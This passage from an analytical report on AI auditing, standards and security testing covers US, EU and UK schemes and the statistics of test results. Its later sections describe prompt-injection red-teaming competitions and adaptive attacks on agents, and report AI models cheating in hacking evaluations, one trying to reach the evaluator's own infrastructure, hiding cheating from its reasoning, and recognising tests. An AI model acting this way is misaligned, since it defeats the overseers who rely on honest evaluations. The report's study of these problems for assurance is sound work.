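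The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, set themselves five requirements. The procedure had to cover both process and outcomes, include every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have some evidence that it works. The result has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, from the first decision to build a system to monitoring it in use.
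2. An interview protocol contains questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects.
3. A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor uses it to grade both the process and its results.
4. A report template, modelled on business accounting, sets out the findings and recommended improvements.

If an assessor applied this to the energy supplier's billing chatbot, the interviews might reveal that the engineers thought the legal team had approved automatic refunds, while the lawyers had never heard of them. An attack on the chatbot would not reveal this misunderstanding.

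Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

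This support is modest because the researchers applied their own method in both pilots, and six interviews show what experts think of the procedure rather than what it achieves. The researchers do not claim that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies across many fields to establish. They accept that a one-off audit might find similar problems, and they see comparable results as the main advantage of a standard procedure. Their definition of "third-party" is loose, requiring only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department would qualify, although the ISO/IEC definitions would class that as a first-party assessment. Neither pilot involved a frontier developer with secrets to protect.

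### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The better known, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems and models. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, IVOs must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

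California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify independent auditors of AI developers (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). Working groups will help identify the safety standards under the law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. An early draft from 2025 offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. A later version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for measuring whether a system complied with state law, and advanced standards for measuring whether it went well beyond that.

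McNerney's summary of the signed law mentions neither the commission nor any protection from lawsuits. The benefit to a developer seems to be a report from a state-approved verifier that it can show to customers, insurers and courts. That may attract a company whose customers already ask for evidence, but it is a weak incentive for a developer that expects a bad report.

The second law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

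This definition fits the idea of assessing the developer, but it uses state law as the standard. California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though legislators dropped a requirement for regular outside audits before passing the bill. A covered audit under SB 53 could therefore establish that a developer followed its safety framework without evaluating whether the framework was adequate.

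The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both new laws. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed, and that companies might face a different regime in each state. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. A U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification but has not become law.

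### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord came almost four months after the executive order on testing frontier models and concerns the companies' own controls rather than government tests.

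One proposal calls for four layers of oversight. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) during training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else.

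The external layer is close to what Brundage and colleagues want, because it examines the company's controls as well as its products. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms in much the same words.

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

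Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will apply, and it could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Hiring early could help, because the auditor can object to weak standards before they are final, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026) raises this conflict in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, objecting that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both honour the accord with audits of very different quality. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the gap she describes is real. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which leaves the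 companies under audit to fill that gap.

### The duty in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves.

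To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk being evaluated and skill in testing models, keep its own information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train its next model to pass the same tests.

The code lets a developer skip the outside tests for a given risk if its model is at least as safe, in that respect, as one that has already gone through the full process. The developer can also skip them if it searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In that second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

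The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to search hard for them. The European Commission has a backstop that California and the White House lack, since it can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. In June 2026, the EU named 60 experts to its scientific advisory panel. The duty in the code covers the model, however, and does not require an audit of the whole company.

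### Britain's roadmap and an American clearinghouse

The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assessments: certify the professionals who do them, certify the procedures they use, or accredit the firms that employ them. The government chose to start with professionals because too few agreed standards exist to accredit firms against.

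The government planned to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information developers should give them. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. None of this requires developers to hire an auditor. That makes sense as a first step, since requiring audits before there are competent auditors would mostly produce bad audits, but auditors also need customers.

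In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations, which would gather methods and findings that now stay within separate companies and laboratories. If one evaluator found that a common safety test gave false reassurance, others could stop using it. The clearinghouse would also help readers compare audits, which neither the White House accord nor the California laws yet make easy. Developers would have to agree to share embarrassing results, and the clearinghouse would need strong security to protect its records of unfixed weaknesses.

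### Too few auditors and immature methods

All these schemes require experts who are in short supply. An earlier British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, but only 84 of them specialised in it, and few could test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. Six of the world's largest AI companies are now looking for auditors to meet the same year-end deadline. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and evidence; most firms have only one of the two.

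Brundage and colleagues reply that firms can work in consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do. Accountants and AI testers have begun to work together. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Consortia make better use of existing experts but do not increase their number, so the schemes will probably compete for the same people for the next few years, and developers would also like to hire many of them.

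Some critics doubt that even skilled auditors have good enough tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring new perspectives, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Experts also disagree about the main risks and how they might arise. Developers may already be selling a new generation of models by the time researchers have a reliable test for the previous one.

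This objection is serious for judgements about a model's behaviour but much less so for checks on a company's conduct. Auditors do not need new scientific methods to find out whether a test environment was connected to the internet, whether anyone read the monitoring alerts or whether the board saw a warning before a launch. Audits could start with such questions while research continues, as long as the reports do not present the answers as proof that the model is safe.

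### Box-ticking and protection for companies

An audit can become a routine that changes nothing. Since 2023, New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found 18 summaries. Because the law lets employers decide whether their software falls under it, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

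Brundage and colleagues name box-ticking as one of the main dangers to their proposal. To counter it, they would let auditors choose the methods and measures, widen the scope when they find something unexpected, and withhold some test criteria from companies that might prepare for them. However, two auditors with that much freedom could reach different verdicts on the same developer, which is the problem standards are supposed to solve. A fixed core of checks with room for the auditor to go further would be a reasonable compromise, and the maturity matrix from Carnegie Mellon is one indication of what that core could look like.

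Some also fear that audits will shield companies from liability. A developer could commission a narrow assessment, publish the favourable conclusion and, after an accident, tell a court that independent experts had approved its controls. The early version of SB 813 would have written this kind of defence into law. Supporters of such a defence argue that developers will not volunteer for a demanding audit unless they get something in return, and that passing one is some evidence that a company has been careful.

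A clean audit should count in a developer's favor only if it was demanding and covered whatever went wrong. A clean report on information security should not help a company whose chatbot gave lethal medical advice. Brundage and colleagues would give legal protection to researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but they warn against leaving a gap in liability. For developers, they look to insurance and public procurement instead. An insurer could charge an audited company less, and a government could refuse to buy from an unaudited one. Both have reason to read the report closely, because the insurer pays if the audit missed something and the government has to use the product.

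## What a security test can prove

Each of the designs described so far includes tests, but a pass means something different in each. In China, it means that a score reached a published threshold. In a Common Criteria evaluation, it means that a product did what its maker claimed. Under the EU's internal control procedure, it can mean that a provider met a limit it set for itself. How much a pass proves depends on how many inputs the testers tried and, above all, on who chose those inputs.

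### Four ways to test a system

Suppose the energy supplier wants to know whether a complaint email could hijack its billing chatbot. It has four main methods to choose from:

| Method | What the testers do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question bank | Ask prepared questions and judge the answers | How often the answers are acceptable on subjects the bank's writers thought of |
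| Automated benchmark | Plant known attacks in simulated tasks and let software score the outcome | Resistance to attacks that people have already discovered |
| Human red-teaming | Pay people to break the system | What those people can find with the time and reward on offer |
| Adaptive testing | Let a person or program revise each failed attack after seeing how the system responded | How success grows with the attacker's skill and number of tries |

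Question banks and benchmarks are easy to repeat, so the supplier could run one every time the AI developer replaced the model. Two laboratories using the same benchmark should also get similar results. But the attacks never change. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, notes that a real attacker can revise a hidden instruction until it works. Its adaptive version starts with an attack from the fixed set. If the agent resists, a program rewrites the attack based on the agent's response and tries again.

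Adaptive tests are more realistic but harder to turn into a standard, because the result depends on the attacker as well as the system, and a weak attacker can make even an insecure chatbot look secure.

### What a clean run of 1,000 tests shows

Imagine that testers send the chatbot 1,000 malicious emails and it resists them all. Its failure rate could be zero, or just low enough for the testers to have missed it. If it fails with probability *p* on each email, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* emails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

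(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With no failures in 1,000 emails, the testers can be fairly confident that the chatbot fails on less than 0.3% of similar emails. If it received 10,000 such emails a year, about 30 attacks could still succeed.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, a target people often borrow from aviation. The same formula requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one system about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and a single failure would extend the test.

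### What 900 passes in 1,000 show

Now suppose the chatbot gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, just enough for the Chinese pass mark. The best estimate of its pass rate is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%.

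So 900 passes do not establish that the chatbot answers acceptably at least 90% of the time. For 95% confidence, testers would need about 916. A chatbot with a true rate of 89% would reach 900 in about one test out of six. If its provider could run the test five times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 60%. A standard can close this loophole by making providers report every run.

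The total score also doesn't show which risks the failures involve. If a test has 25 questions on each risk, a chatbot could fail every question on four risks and still score 900. Even if it answers all 25 questions on one risk correctly, the result shows only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate for that risk is below about 11%.

### What repeated attempts add

Attackers can try again. If an attack works once in 100 tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. After about 300 tries, that chance is 95%. The testers' equation applies here too, so an attacker needs about 3/*p* tries to be fairly sure of exploiting a flaw, the same number testers need to be fairly sure of seeing it. But an attacker can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, while testers may have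 only a week.

Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported how often strong attacks broke through that model's defences in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | If every try were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured success rate of repeated attacks rises more slowly than the single-attempt rate would predict, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If a chatbot failed half the time on one task and never on another, its average failure rate would be 25%, but no number of attempts would breach more than one of the two tasks. Testers who extrapolate from a single-attempt rate can therefore overstate the danger. They should measure success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating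 it.

### Why the formulas fail against an attacker

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the system will receive in use. For ordinary customers, the supplier can approximate this by sampling last year's emails. The supplier can't sample future attacks this way, because attackers choose their inputs after studying the system and may settle on a rare wording that 1,000 random emails would almost certainly miss.

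The test emails may not be independent either. Testers often write many variants of a few ideas. If 1,000 emails contain only 12 ideas, and the variants of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run 12 trials. The upper bound after a clean run then rises from 0.3% to 22%.

Test results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A buyer could not have used a certificate based on the first setting to judge the model's security in the second.

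### The agent red-teaming competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a large public test of how well AI agents withstand indirect prompt injections under common conditions. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

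The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each one, the participant controlled a single piece of text that the agent read, such as an email or web page, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. For example, an agent asked to find urgent emails might mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent's final message also concealed what had happened. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

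Across the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants breached Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For a buyer who expects determined attackers, the number of scenarios breached is more useful than the success rate, because an attacker who has found a method can use it again.

The success rate also depends heavily on what the organisers count. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including exploratory ones, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing the same successes by only the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging would give 12.8%. The concealment rule also lowers the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but it often revealed the attack in its final message. The rule excludes those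 attempts even though they can still cause harm, such as when an agent sends a customer's money to a thief.

For agents that use tools, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which is far more precise than the evidence justifies. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and participants reused methods that worked, so the attempts were not independent. The paper warns against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. It also calls them an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see more of the conversation than most attackers would. That claim seems too strong, since more skilled attackers in the same position could succeed more often.

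The comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. Most models faced a similar number of participants, and their order stayed largely the same throughout the competition. When the researchers reused successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time, while none that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models took part, co-wrote the paper, but the hidden model names and automated checks left them little room to favour their own.

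CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like these can help users choose a model, but that evaluators must keep updating their tests. A single attempt at an attack also reveals little. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test of 19 models using attacks that had worked in an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts. One query produced a violation in 20–60% of the tested behaviours, and after ten queries the share was close to 100% for most models.

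### Defences against attackers who adapt

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly made weak defences look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, so the results cannot be used to rank the 12, but they do show that the original tests failed to measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

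The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller in some later work, but it remains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on two small open models with various defences. When the attacker could adapt, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. Some defences that did best on the fixed tests failed up to half the time against adaptive attacks.

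Newer models resist attacks better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for attacks. They asked it to make the target do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising danger. Even the most robust models followed some planted instructions when facing the strongest versions of this attacker. Three open-weight models resisted poorly despite high scores on tests of general ability.

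Every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested became much less resistant as the attacker improved. An attack success rate on a security certificate would therefore be close to meaningless unless the certificate also described the attacker. The only adaptive attacker the researchers found that anyone could freely download and rerun had very little success, even against older models. Researchers often keep stronger attackers private to prevent misuse. This creates a problem for standards bodies, which want tests that any laboratory can reproduce, because modern models already pass the tests that are easiest to reproduce.

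An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker was unsuitable. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist hidden instructions, tested its own defence with such an attack, but the attacker never got close enough to success to learn from its mistakes. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of security and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks. A standard should require the same restraint, for example by making testers show that their attacker can break a comparable system.

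Software around the model has done better than the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep information secret. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. The one that held was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/*n* formula would put its failure rate below 0.02%, but that figure is not very reliable because the attacks were not a random sample. A better reason for confidence is that an assessor can read the filter's code and work out what it blocks. Checking answers for known secrets is also a narrower task than recognising every harmful reply.

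### Leaked answers, saturated tests and models that cheat

Even a well-designed test can stop measuring what its designers intended. Developers sometimes accidentally train a model on test questions. They may then publish a contamination disclosure, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains as a statement that the model had seen test material before its evaluation. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test. CAISI searched its records of 40 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the web and one in which o3 had. NIST (2025) points out that such shortcuts also make comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the evaluator's intentions gets a lower score.

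A test is saturated when nearly every system scores close to full marks, so the results no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. Fixed benchmarks for hijacking agents became saturated in 2025. Gray Swan has responded by repeating its competition with new scenarios and models, most recently in August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New tests address saturation but make results harder to compare across years, because the same 2% may reflect very different levels of security.

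Models also cheat without anyone telling them to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked sometimes broke the rules of the institute's hacking tests, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the exercise. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. Models often did not admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

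The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and it knows of no undetected cheating that affects them. Outside testers may not have time to do this. Cheating matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as those under the American executive order, where it could push a model over a threshold it would not otherwise reach. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* advised organisations to control and monitor agents during evaluations, and to verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

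### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so a test may reveal little about how they usually behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal states, the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

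As cheema points out, Anthropic does not estimate how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might be more careful in a test, or it might take a risk because it believes the consequences are not real. Until someone measures the effect, 1,000 clean trials support a conclusion only about how the model behaves when it may suspect a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

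The evidence comes from audits of a model's general conduct, and it is less clear how much the problem affects tests with hidden instructions. Evaluators could find out by running the same attacks in realistic copies of customers' work and in obviously artificial tasks, then comparing the results.

### The tested version and the deployed version

Buyers use a model together with filters, instructions and monitoring, and developers can change any of these without changing the model's name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable sent questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions where this happened at under 5% on average. The share could be far higher in a security test, because testers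 deliberately ask questions that trigger the switch.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators had to choose between a "pure" evaluation, which tried to exclude the weaker model's answers, and a "practical" one, which included refusals and switches. Both are legitimate. The pure evaluation suits a government that wants to know what a stolen model could do, and the practical one suits the energy supplier.

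Safeguards can affect a model's results enough to change a verdict. paddo (2026) noted in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of computer tasks because of its safeguards. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack had reached the weaker fallback model, so a report on the main model alone would have missed them all. Certificates should therefore name the safeguards and settings as well as the model.

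### The AI Act leaves the metric and threshold to the provider

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two studies of what a provider would have to measure to comply both find that the law leaves most of that decision to the provider.

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices a provider must make when assessing accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on and what score is good enough. Their main example is an app that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. If two people in 1,000 have the disease, a program that never reports it is 99.8% accurate but medically useless. Plain accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, so even the choice of metric involves a judgement about whom to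 protect.

The Act requires providers to list their metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to add procedures for choosing and checking metrics. They doubt that the standards will set acceptable levels for those metrics, because the uses of AI systems are too varied and researchers do not agree on suitable error rates.

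*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about robustness, which broadly means that performance stays stable when conditions change. Article 15 provides no metrics or acceptable limits for robustness, so a provider has to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. For a program that reads medical scans, the disturbance might be a different scanner. For the hiring program, it might be an unusual CV layout, or hidden text added by an applicant to improve their ranking.

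Their remedy resembles the sector profiles that defenders of general standards suggest. Standards for particular fields would list the relevant risks and suitable tests. A shared collection of methods, open to proposed additions from providers, would keep the tests up to date. This would narrow the provider's choices considerably, although someone would still have to set the limits.

### Fixed thresholds or documented judgement

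The case for a fixed threshold is that it takes this decision away from the company that profits from a lenient answer. Levy and Perl argue that a test result has a definite meaning only against a publicly stated limit, and that anyone can later repeat the test against the same limit to confirm or invalidate a certificate. A fixed threshold also lets buyers compare products and small developers know what they have to achieve. Documented judgement offers neither advantage. Under the draft European standard on risk management, for example, competitors can set different limits and both comply.

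Supporters of documented judgement reply that a single number can precisely measure the wrong thing. The useless melanoma app, for example, would do well on a fixed accuracy score. Companies would also train their systems to pass the chosen test, and a limit that was demanding when a committee wrote it could be trivial or impossible to meet by the time it took effect. A written justification can cover the particular use, the people affected and the consequences of each kind of error.

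The competition and the adaptive tests suggest that, at present, resistance to attack is better assessed by judgement than by a bare number. "No more than 5% of attacks may succeed" is not a usable requirement until the standard specifies the attacker, the number of tries, the setting and what counts as an attempt. But the same results give equally good reason to doubt a provider's unsupported statement that its tests were adequate. Before setting a limit, a sensible standard would require testers to use at least one adaptive attacker, report results at several budgets, disclose every run and name the exact configuration. Firm limits already make sense where ordinary software enforces the rule, as with the £50 cap on refunds, and where failures come from ordinary inputs that testers can sample.

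Several kinds of evidence could change that balance. The most important is evidence on whether scores predict what happens in use. If chatbots that pass a given threshold suffer clearly fewer successful attacks than similar ones that fail it, the threshold is useful. Checking this would require incident reports that identify the version involved, which few organisations publish. A cheaper experiment would send the same system to five laboratories. If two passed it and three failed it under the same standard, the scores would not yet be reliable enough to use in deciding who may sell a product.

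Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, regulators could also compare the limits that providers choose for themselves. Stricter limits for more dangerous uses would support leaving the choice to providers' judgement. If similar hiring programs had very different limits for no good reason, legislators would have grounds to set a limit themselves. Repeated competitions could test a third option, a relative threshold, which would require a product to resist attacks about as well as the best comparable products on sale. This would work only if models rank in roughly the same order when the attackers change. The order held during the 2025 competition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest model on the attacks that researchers later replayed.

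## Who writes the standards, and how fast

A committee that chooses the attacker, the number of tries and the pass mark for a security test also decides how much risk the public will bear. In China, a state committee makes that choice, while in the EU it falls largely to CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose standards can gain legal effect. Critics complain that the companies subject to these rules have too much say in them, and that committees working by consensus are too slow for AI. Fixing both problems at once is hard because involving more people usually takes more time.

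### Who sits on JTC 21

The most quoted figures on the membership of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its report *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together. It put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%, or about 13 people. According to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies.

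JTC 21 does not publish a list of members, so the group could count only the people it managed to identify. The European Commission, which can see the list, said at the time that it had more than 200 names, and the committee's website gives a figure of more than 300. If there were 200 members, the corporate share could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 unidentified members were. With 300 members, the range would be 26% to 78%. The count shows that industry has a large presence on the committee but not that it has a majority.

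The Commission has made statements that support both sides. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry still made up the majority of participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, but did not say how many experts had answered.

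Both sides could be right if the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independent, because company employees alone make up only 38% of the campaigners' sample. Publishing each expert's employer would settle the question, but the Commission says it doesn't have this information either. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. China's standard for generative AI, by contrast, names the organisations that drafted it.

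A headcount is also a rough measure of influence, because national standards bodies cast the votes rather than companies. Organisations gain influence before the vote by having people who can spend weeks on a draft and attend every meeting. Some of these people represent interests other than big business. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this work with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), although the money has to cover standards in all fields.

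### What standards work costs smaller firms

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, each with between five and about 4,000 employees. They included Mistral, a French model developer, and Helsing, a German defence company. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has a professional interest in how the standards turn out.

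The main burden of taking part is staff time. Small firms put their few people on the product and leave standards to industry associations, which have to combine the interests of many members. Larger companies can send their own experts, who influence the standards and learn what is coming. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, so a start-up outside the committee may first see a draft at the public enquiry, long after a competitor on the committee has begun to prepare for it.

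Complying with the finished standards also takes time. Organisations that had dealt with similar digital rules said they often needed more than 12 months to adapt, but the timetable then in force would have left them six to eight. Early-stage start-ups had particular trouble planning for standards they couldn't yet read. Each standard typically costs €100 to €300, so buying all of the roughly 35 then planned would cost €3,500 to €10,500. That is a nuisance for a five-person company, but much less than the salary of someone who attends standards meetings.

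Twenty-three interviews can show what kinds of difficulty firms face, but not how common each one is. Interviews with AI providers also cannot establish the paper's broader claim that large US technology and consulting companies often form the majority on standards committees. Establishing that would require the committees' membership lists.

### From a cracked building to AI standards

The legal dispute over private committees goes back to a case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard for crushed rock was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. James Elliott Construction had sued its rock supplier after a youth centre it built in Dublin cracked. The rock under the floors contained pyrite, which can make rock swell, and the case depended partly on the standard. In its ruling, the Court relied partly on the Commission's control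 over the standard-setting process, including its duty to subject the work to "detailed monitoring".

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used this ruling as the basis for a complaint to the European Ombudsman. It argued that if harmonised standards are law, the people who write them should follow the principles that apply to lawmaking, such as openness and accountability. Using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model, it wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

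The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the AI standards are meant to help protect fundamental rights, so the committees will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, engineers cannot measure how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject in the way they can measure how much pyrite a building will tolerate.

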